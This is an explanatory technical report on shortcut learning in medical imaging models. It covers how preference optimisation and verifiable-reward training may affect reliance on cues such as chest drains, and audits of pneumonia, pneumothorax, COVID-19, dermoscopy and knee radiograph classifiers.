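# Shortcuts in medical imaging models and the effect of preference optimisation on them

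## What shortcuts are and how imaging models are trained

Medical imaging models take a radiograph, a scan or a photograph and return a diagnosis, a probability or a written report. Developers train them by collecting past images with known answers and adjusting the parameters of a neural network until its outputs match those answers. The network may learn a diagnostic rule based on the disease itself, but it may also learn one based on something that tends to accompany the disease, such as a tube that a surgeon inserted, a marker that one hospital places on its films, or the wording of the question. Researchers call this second kind of rule a shortcut, and it can work well in one hospital but fail in another.

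Many newer models write text, and their developers often add a training stage called preference optimisation. This stage uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and trains the model to make that answer more probable relative to the other. It might weaken a shortcut if the preferred answers correct mistakes the shortcut caused, or strengthen it if they follow the same cue.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their smallest demonstration, every training picture showed either a star at the top right or bottom left, or a moon at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on these pictures classified new ones correctly when the positions followed the same pattern, but did no better than guessing when the positions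 changed. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by position. Most benchmarks use a test set from the same source as the training data, and such a test set cannot show which of these rules a network has learned.

### A drain on a radiograph

Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. Clinicians often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up plainly on a radiograph. The causal diagram is short:

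```
pneumothorax --> air around the lung --------> image
pneumothorax --> treatment --> chest drain --> image
```

Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A model predicts in the opposite direction, from the image X to the probability of the disease Y, written P(Y|X). Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call such a task anticausal. They add that the causal direction is harder to determine when the label comes from a radiologist's report, because the radiologist may also have seen blood test results.

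The visible air is a causal feature because the disease itself produces it, regardless of treatment. Pneumothorax also leads to the drain, but only through a decision to treat, which varies between wards and hospitals. The correlation between drain and diagnosis is therefore spurious, meaning that it may not hold in another hospital or patient group. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) more formally defines a spurious correlation as one between the target and any feature that people have not designated as relevant to the task. It becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as with the drain, while others come from data collection.

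A confounder, by contrast, is a common cause that makes two variables correlate. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and so could exploit each hospital's pneumonia rate. The hospital is the confounder because it determines both the token and the mix of patients. Many machine learning papers call the cue itself a "confounder", which *Navigating Shortcuts* advises against. It also points out that dealing with confounders is not enough, because even in a plain chain A → B → C, an intervention can break predictions from one variable to another. The drain is at the end of such a chain.

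The diagram simplifies the medical relationship between pneumothorax and support devices. Three pulmonologists agreed on arrows in both directions between the two for the causal graph in *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026), because placing a central venous catheter can cause a pneumothorax.

Now some invented numbers. A hospital supplies 1,000 radiographs, of which 100 show a pneumothorax.

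| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No pneumothorax | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The rule "drain means pneumothorax" has a sensitivity (the share of diseased images it flags) of 80% and a specificity (the share of disease-free images it clears) of 98%. It gets 962 of the 1,000 images right, an accuracy of 96.2%. Researchers studying this shortcut use similar proportions. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), 75% of the pneumothorax cases in the deliberately skewed training data contain a drain.

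The rule would miss more cases in an emergency department, where most patients have not been treated yet. If 100 of 1,000 radiographs again show a pneumothorax, but only 5 of these and none of the other 900 show a drain, sensitivity falls to 5%. Accuracy is still 90.5%, because the rule classifies all 900 images without a pneumothorax correctly, but a program that always answered "no pneumothorax" would reach 90%. The 95 cases the rule misses are the untreated ones, which a detector is meant to find.

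Accuracy hides this partly because it depends on how common the disease is. Researchers more often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Most classifiers return a score, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen disease-free one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The drain rule has an AUC of 0.89 in the first hospital and 0.525 in the emergency department.

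An AUC of 0.89 would look respectable to anyone with data only from the first hospital. But that same data can expose the rule. Comparing only the undrained pneumothoraces with the same 900 other images gives an AUC of 0.49, slightly worse than chance. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) found a milder gap of the same kind in real classifiers, for drains on chest radiographs.

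### Why average error does not penalise the rule

Standard training minimises the average error over all training images. In the first hospital, the drain rule makes 38 errors in 1,000 images. A second invented rule uses only the lung and, with or without a drain, detects 85% of pneumothoraces and clears 95% of the other images. It misses 15 cases and raises 45 false alarms, so the drain rule has the lower average error, at 3.8% against 6.0%. In the emergency department, the lung rule is still 94.0% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the drain rule, but the training set contains no images from there.

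The drain rule makes 38 errors. It misclassifies all 20 images with a pneumothorax but no drain, and all 18 with a drain but no pneumothorax. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where a model does worst, is therefore zero. Its average accuracy is still 96.2%, because the two groups together make up only 3.8% of the data.

Training usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, rather than the error count. With no information beyond the 10% prevalence, the lowest average cross-entropy in the first hospital is 0.325 (in natural logarithms). The presence or absence of a drain alone lowers it to 0.143, so a model can remove more than half of the loss without using anything from the lung. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once a simple predictor fits. The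 relevant feature here, a thin rim of air, is also easier to miss than a drain, and according to *Navigating Shortcuts*, models tend towards the spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier.

The tendency to learn easy features only partly explains why a model relies on the drain. Even if training recovered P(Y|X) for this hospital exactly, that probability would depend on the drain, because the drain adds information about the diagnosis wherever the lung is hard to read. More images from the same hospital would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this dependence.

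The drain is good evidence of pneumothorax, and a radiologist would treat it as such. The definition of a shortcut therefore has to start from the task. The drain is relevant to a program that records who has been treated, but it is a shortcut for one that looks for untreated cases. The distinction is not always this clear, and Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* that suppressing a nuisance cue can also remove clinically useful information.

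The obvious precaution against shortcuts is to test the model on data from another source, but this is far from routine. Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in only 173.

### Classifiers, vision-language models and supervised fine-tuning

An image classifier returns one score for each item on a fixed list of findings. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, is a common example in chest radiograph research. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as an answer to a question or a radiology report. It generates this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-Vision are medical VLMs.

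VLMs can learn more kinds of shortcuts. The cue can be in the image, but it can also be in the question or in the phrases that usually follow one another in reports. A VLM can even produce a plausible answer that does not depend on the image. Visual grounding means that the answer does depend on the relevant content of the image.

Given an image v and a question q, a model produces the answer y with probability π(y | v, q). In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a pretrained model further on reference answers, raising log π(y | v, q) for each one. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in the classifier, summed over the tokens of the answer, so the argument about average error also applies here. If the reference answer for an image with a chest tube is "right-sided pneumothorax", SFT raises the probability of those words, and the loss doesn't depend on whether the model used the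 lung or the tube to predict them.

### Learning from preferences

SFT needs people to write good answers. Judging which of two answers is better is often easier, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization*. People compare pairs of answers from a model that has been through SFT, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r. The fitting assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which answer A is preferred to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, so answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred.

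In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with a high reward. A penalty keeps it close to the reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model as it was before this phase. Training maximises the average reward minus this penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model.

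Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the best possible model under the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Solving this for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains contains only the model and its reference. For an image and a question, in the notation of Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, the loss is

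$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid v,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid v,q)}\right)\right]$$

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The model in training is π_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, and 𝔼 is the average over all preference pairs. Each fraction is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, so its logarithm is positive if the answer has become more likely since training began. The constant β sets how strongly the loss keeps the new model close to the reference.

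At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with β = 0.1 falls only to 0.626. When β is small, therefore, the model can still reduce the loss a lot by moving further. Each update gives the most weight to the pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

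The DPO loss depends on the probability of each answer as a whole, which reflects its length, phrasing and clinical content together. It has no term for why one answer was better. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues explain that expert comparisons of medical answers are expensive, so developers commonly use the existing reference answer as the preferred one. The preferred and rejected answers may then differ in style as well as correctness. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that DPO generally converges to a solution that puts some weight on such spurious features.

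An image cue enters the preference data less directly. Both answers in a standard DPO pair refer to the same image, so a drain alone cannot distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one, but the combination of a drain in the image and "pneumothorax" in the answer can. Suppose developers made one pair from every radiograph in the invented hospital, with one answer asserting a pneumothorax and the other denying it, and always preferred the correct answer. They would prefer the assertion in 80 of the 98 pairs with a drain and in 20 of the 902 without. The preference data would therefore contain the full correlation between drains and pneumothorax, even though every label was correct.

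### Rewards from a rule

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a rule to compute the reward, for example 1 if the final answer matches the reference label and 0 if it does not. It is not preference learning, because nobody judges which of two answers is better. Evidence about RLVR therefore does not establish what DPO does to a model.

The two are easy to confuse because both can use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), whatever the source of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO with scores from a learned reward model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses scores from a rule-based verifier instead, which makes it RLVR.

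For each question, GRPO samples a group of G answers from the current model and computes their rewards r₁ to r_G. Each answer then receives an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation of those rewards. The advantage measures how far an answer scored above or below its group's average, in standard deviations. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the others. Older methods trained a further network to estimate how much reward to expect, and GRPO replaces that estimate with the group mean. The full objective, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it, averages over the group the quantity

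$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a margin ε in a single round, and the last term is the KL penalty again. Some versions leave the penalty out.

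A reward for the final answer is the same whether the model relied on the lung or the drain. If all answers in a group earn the same reward, every numerator in the advantage formula is zero, and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. So if a model always gets drained pneumothoraces right by relying on the drain, the reward on those images does nothing to reduce that reliance. On the 20 undrained images, a correction can begin only if at least one sampled answer is right.

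### Measuring reliance and amplification

A cue can be present inside a model without affecting its answers. Phuntsho and colleagues describe an experiment on UNI, a model for microscope images of tissue, in which a classifier could predict the source hospital from UNI's internal features with an AUC of 0.948. This shows that UNI encodes the hospital, but not that any diagnosis depended on it. A model relies on a cue if its answer changes when the cue changes, so demonstrating reliance requires an intervention.

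Reliance here means how often the answer changes when the cue changes and the pathology does not. Take n images and make a second version of each, vᵢ′, in which the only difference is the cue, for instance a drain that an editor has painted out. Then

$$R(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[a_\pi(v_i, q_i) \neq a_\pi(v_i', q_i)\big]$$

where a_π is the model's answer and the bracket counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. For a text cue, the question changes and the image stays. On the 98 drained images of the invented hospital, the drain rule has a reliance of 100% and the lung rule of 0%.

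The number needs careful interpretation. Painting out a drain may blur the rim of air beside it, which changes the pathology too. VLMs that sample their answers also give different answers to the same image by chance, so a sound experiment measures how often this happens by repeating the unedited images.

Amplification is the change in this number over preference training, R(π_pref) − R(π_ref), where π_pref is the model after that training. A negative value means that reliance fell. Suppose reliance on the drain is 30% in the reference model and 42% after DPO, a rise of 12 points. The preferences may not have caused the whole rise, because the DPO run also put the model through thousands of further updates on images from the same hospital, with the same link between drains and pneumothorax. Further SFT on those images might have raised reliance by a similar amount. If a copy of the reference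 model goes through an equal amount of further SFT and ends at 40%, the preference objective accounts for only 2 of the 12 points.

Rafailov and colleagues ran a control of this type for a different purpose. They trained a "Preferred-FT" model with supervised learning on the preferred answers alone. In their summarisation experiment, Preferred-FT and DPO started from the same SFT model. Preferred-FT hardly improved on that model, while DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, with GPT-4 as judge. The extra exposure to good answers could not explain DPO's gain, so the likely cause was the contrast with the rejected answers and the way DPO uses it.

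Applying this to shortcuts means giving both copies the same starting point, images, questions and preferred answers. The amount of training is harder to equalise because DPO processes two answers for every one in SFT and often uses a different learning rate, but an equal number of updates is a reasonable convention. Using the same images is more important, because they contain the correlation between drain and disease.

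## Audits across hospitals and patient subgroups

In an audit, researchers take a trained classifier as it is and compare its accuracy on images from different hospitals, or across groups of patients at the same hospital. This is easier to arrange than measuring the classifier's reliance on a cue directly, which requires pairs of images that differ only in that cue. Hospitals do not collect such pairs. The best-known examples of shortcuts in medical imaging come from audits of convolutional networks between 2018 and 2020.

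### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test images.

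| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did worse on the other hospital's images than on images from their own. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana images, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the NIH model is 0.644 to 0.807).

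The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. The pooled AUC can be higher because it measures how often the model ranks an image with pneumonia above one without, including when the two images come from different hospitals. At the hospitals' overall pneumonia rates, roughly 73% of the pairs in the pool combine an image with pneumonia from Mount Sinai and one without from NIH, and a model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. The published figures imply that the joint model ranked nearly all of them correctly. Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that ignored the image and ranked each case by its hospital's pneumonia rate, which had an AUC of 0.861.

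With the threshold set to detect at least 95% of pneumonias in each test set, the joint model correctly classified 70.6% of pneumonia-free images as negative in the pooled test set, but only 45.1% at Mount Sinai, 23.4% at NIH and 23.0% in Indiana. Someone relying on the pooled result would expect about 29 false alarms per 100 pneumonia-free images, but Indiana would have 77.

The joint model, trained on pooled data from two hospitals, had an AUC of 0.931 on the internal test and 0.815 in Indiana. This drop does not show that pooling damaged the model, because the joint model still had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, although the confidence intervals overlap. The difference between the two training hospitals had mainly inflated the internal result.

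Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that mark left and right helped, but the network did not need them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image each indicated NIH with at least 95% probability.

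Training and testing at one hospital does not remove the problem. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable radiographs came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department could help a model predict it. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

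These last results concern what models encode. To test whether the pneumonia models also used the hospital to make predictions, Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and equal rates in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

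| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did internally and the worse it did in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the first table because the Indiana patients and their labels are the same in every row, so they cannot explain the widening gap. However, the training cases are less varied in the most extreme cohorts, where 990 of the 1,000 pneumonias come from a single hospital, and this may account for part of the loss in Indiana.

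### Pneumothorax with and without a drain

Zech and colleagues warned that a pneumothorax classifier might learn to detect chest tubes, which often appear in the positive NIH images. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues audited a DenseNet-121 that Zech had trained on the NIH images. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest tube. He then labelled the test cases by whether they showed one.

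The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged images that show the disease, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. In the test set, 80% of pneumothorax cases had a drain, the same share as in the previous section's hypothetical hospital, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients who had already been treated.

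The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If each comparison had used the same disease-free images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91. The comparison groups probably differed, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for the general problem in which a labelled class contains unrecognised subsets and a model may do much worse on some of them. A shortcut is only one possible cause. They also examined a hip fracture network with an AUC of 0.994, which caught 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. In MURA, a collection of bone and joint radiographs labelled normal or abnormal, another network had an AUC of 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The lower figure was partly due to poor labelling, since only 60%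 of the degenerative cases were labelled abnormal.

The drain gap could also arise partly because clinicians often let a small pneumothorax heal without a drain, so the undrained cases may be harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the drained cases to have better labels, which could also contribute. A stricter audit would compare drained and undrained pneumothoraces of similar size and check whether a drain beside a fully expanded lung causes a false alarm.

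Such an audit also depends on someone noticing the subgroup. The most thorough alternative is for experts to list the clinically important subsets in advance and label them all in the test data, but this takes a lot of their time and misses any subset they did not think of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method. They took the network's internal features for all test images of one class, grouped similar images with a standard clustering algorithm (k-means), and looked for two clusters with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a radiologist inspecting them would quickly have spotted the pattern. In MURA, the clusters hardly differed in their share of hardware (29% and 26%) or degenerative disease (12% and 8%).

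### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Many developers who built COVID-19 detectors in 2020 took all their positive radiographs from one collection and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, describe this as near worst-case confounding. If S is the source of an image and Y = 1 means COVID-19, then

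$$P(Y=1 \mid S=\text{positive collection}) = 1, \qquad P(Y=1 \mid S=\text{negative collection}) = 0$$

Any systematic difference between the collections, such as marker style, cropping or patient position, then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. No image contradicts a rule that recognises the source, whereas in the invented hospital 38 images contradicted the drain rule, so using the lung could lower the training loss. A rule that recognises the source can bring the training loss close to zero without any information about the disease, and it scores an AUC of 1 on a test set drawn at random from the same pool. The hospital rule in Zech's data reached an AUC of only 0.861, because both hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia.

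Some of the usual remedies fail as well. Worst-group accuracy cannot expose the rule because the groups needed to test for it (COVID-19 images in the negative collection and COVID-free images in the positive one) are empty. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a popular family of methods, which trains a network to produce features that do not reveal the source, cannot work either. When source and diagnosis coincide, removing all information about the source also removes all information about the diagnosis.

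The researchers first reproduced the common design in their own experiment. Dataset I combined positives from a repository of 408 COVID-19 radiographs, mostly cropped from figures in scientific publications, with negatives from the NIH collection. Dataset II was meant to be better because its positives and negatives came from the same region, Valencia in Spain, and the same research team. However, the negatives were from one hospital and an earlier period, while the positives were from several hospitals. The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

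The networks trained on Dataset I did well on new images from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on new images from Dataset II but poorly on Dataset I. The researchers had not expected this second result, which collecting images within one region had not prevented.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the drop. A simpler convolutional network and a logistic regression generalised no better, so the size of the model did not explain it. Published figures may show more obvious disease than ordinary hospital images, and the Spanish positives were labelled using laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap persisted. A difference in how the disease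 was defined is therefore a less likely explanation, although patients with visible signs may still have differed in severity between the datasets.

The researchers also looked for the cues the model used. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a prediction, often highlighted the lungs, but also the left/right markers, image edges and shoulders. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. In the example they report, the log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies its odds by about a million. As a baseline, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the markers had a significantly larger effect. The swap tests whether the model relies on the markers, so it connects the fall in accuracy to a specific cue, which the comparison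 between hospitals could not do.

### The limits of external validation

DeGrave and colleagues warn that even a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works in both places. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both internal and external images. If men more often have COVID-19 in both datasets, or if staff image sicker patients from the front in both, a model that uses these cues will keep some of its accuracy without detecting the disease. The researchers found that one cue their classifiers did use, the patient's position, carried over between the datasets.

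Suppose a second hospital treats its patients exactly as the first one does, so that the table of drains and pneumothoraces is the same. The drain rule has an AUC of 0.89 there too, and the external test does not reveal the shortcut. Zech and colleagues make the same point about chest tubes and portable scanners, which reflect medical practice almost everywhere. An external test can reveal reliance on a cue only if the link between that cue and the disease differs at the new hospital, and auditors often do not know whether it does.

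DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, since half of it disappeared in the external test and shared shortcuts may explain some of the rest. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that shortcuts caused the entire loss, and how much they contributed to the remaining performance is unknown.

That assumption matters because accuracy can fall at a new hospital even when a model uses no shortcut. Suppose a hypothetical classifier uses only the lung region and detects 95% of large pneumothoraces and 60% of small ones. Its sensitivity is 88% at a hospital where 80% of cases are large, but 70.5% at one where 30% are large. The only difference is the severity of the disease at each hospital.

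Labelling errors can change measured sensitivity even more. Suppose the classifier is tested at a third hospital, where 100 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, with the same mix of sizes as in the first. It detects 88 of them and clears 95% of healthy patients. If the labels taken from radiology reports also mark 50 healthy patients as positive because a radiologist mentioned a possible pneumothorax, the classifier will flag only two or three of those 50, and its apparent sensitivity will fall from 88% to about 60%.

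The sites in Zech's study differed in both their patients and their labelling standards. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Mount Sinai also counted a report that called pneumonia possible as positive, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate these influences from the effect of the hospital as a cue. Such differences can also improve external results, because a model trained on noisy labels may do better on external images if a physician has selected and labelled clear examples.

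### Skin markings and knee radiographs

Other audits tested a single visible cue or an implausible prediction target, which leaves fewer possible explanations for the result. Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with gentian violet ink before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested how these marks affected a network approved as a medical device in Europe, using three image sets of 130 lesions each. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores and caused more false alarms for benign moles, as Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019) reported.

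A likely source of this error is training data in which doctors had marked melanomas more often than harmless moles. The ink would then be a shortcut like the drain, because its presence reflects a clinician's suspicion. But a model that relies on drains misses untreated patients, while one that relies on ink tends to send healthy patients for unnecessary procedures. The study also shows that the product had received regulatory approval even though an ordinary clinical mark could affect its output.

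Products of this type have since reached general practice. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, evaluated one across primary care clinics in Australia, on lesions that doctors suspected of being melanoma. Testing a product in the clinics where doctors would use it avoids having to guess how their patients differ from those in a research collection. But it measures total error, so tracing errors to ink or any other cue still requires a comparison like Winkler's.

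Researchers at Dartmouth Health in the United States chose prediction targets that a radiograph should not reveal. They trained ResNet18, a small convolutional network, to predict whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) describes the study, which used more than 25,000 knee radiographs of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

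The researchers attribute the link between knee X-rays and eating beans to differences between sites, X-ray machines and years, which may be linked to diet because people in different places eat differently. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, attempts to remove these cues had little success because the network learned other patterns when one was removed. Deleting a marker may therefore not solve the problem.

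The study is less conclusive about how much of the AUC came from the equipment. Beer drinking is also related to sex, age and body weight, all of which can affect how a knee looks, so a network could do somewhat better than chance by using real anatomy. That would still be a shortcut for predicting diet, but not a scanner artefact.

### Camera traces and subgroups without labels

The audits described so far mostly tested classifiers trained for one task. Developers now often begin with a vision encoder, a large pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers for use in many tasks. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined whether such encoders pick up invisible traces of the camera and of image processing. They used everyday photographs, so their numerical results do not carry over to radiographs, but they could control how strongly the traces correlated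 with the image labels, which is rarely possible in hospital audits.

One study measured encoding and reliance separately. For encoding, it trained a simple classifier to predict the camera model or the compression setting from the encoder's output. For reliance, it classified a photograph by finding the most similar ones in a labelled set, and varied the compression of that set. In one version, the photographs of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and in the other, the photographs of the wrong classes did. If compression had no influence, accuracy would be the same in both versions.

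The main experiment used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, recompressed with 22 different settings. Each class (a type of animal or object) was assigned its own setting, and a probability p determined how often an image got the setting of its class rather than a random one. At p = 0, the trained networks could barely identify the compression. As p rose, they encoded it more strongly and relied on it more. With strong correlations, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed in the same pattern as the training set. This is the same gap between internal and external performance that Zech and colleagues found with engineered pneumonia rates, although the cue here is invisible.

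The networks trained on compression patterns also became better at identifying image resizing, camera makes and apertures, which nobody had linked to the classes. Stojnić and colleagues infer that the networks learn to use a broad range of low-level traces instead of one specific artefact. They then tested camera settings directly, using networks trained on three subsets of 6.4 million captioned photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation between settings and subject matter in these subsets was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The networks relied most on the settings when trained on the subset with the strongest correlation, and tended to rely on them least when trained on the one with the weakest.

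Zech's and DeGrave's classifiers both started from networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and could have inherited some sensitivity to image processing from them. The effect of that sensitivity on diagnosis depends on whether processing and disease are correlated in the medical training data, as they were for Mount Sinai's inverted emergency images. Medical encoders can carry the same risk on a larger scale. UNI encodes the source hospital of tissue images, as the previous section described, and *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for finding shortcuts in medical image features, warns that a cue in a pretrained encoder can spread to several tasks built on it.

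Researchers also still use pooled COVID-19 data. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, trained classifiers on a public database that combines images from several hospitals and countries. Their method penalises a network for attending to the area outside the lungs. It raised a DenseNet-121's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, from 0.899 to 0.931. But the test images came from the same pool, so any link between source and diagnosis was also present in testing. A network that attends to the lungs could still be using a hospital cue, because the hospital could be identified from most regions of Zech's radiographs.

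Batchuluun and colleagues also balanced the classes by expanding the 1,345 images of viral pneumonia to 5,000 with flipped, rotated, brightened and blurred copies, and the paper describes splitting the data into training and test sets as a later step. Unless they kept copies of the same radiograph together, some test images were near duplicates of training images. The improvement may be real, but showing that it reflects less reliance on the source would require testing at a hospital outside the pool.

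Auditors can compare only the groups they have labels for. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always follow the categories in hospital records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes a similar argument about properties of the image signal, such as contrast and sharpness, which clinical records do not contain. Software that flags unusual images can help with obvious outliers, but a small change in acquisition may reduce accuracy without causing the image to be flagged.

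The same paper argues against clustering on a network's internal features, the method Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used to find the drains. Training encourages a network to discard variation irrelevant to its task, so a subgroup defined by image quality may leave little trace in the features even when the network performs badly on it. Experiments by Stojnić and colleagues suggest that networks keep such traces when they help to predict the label. Clustering should therefore work best for cues the network has learned to use, like the drain, and less well for a scanner setting that merely makes the disease harder to see.

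## Tests of whether models use race, sex and age

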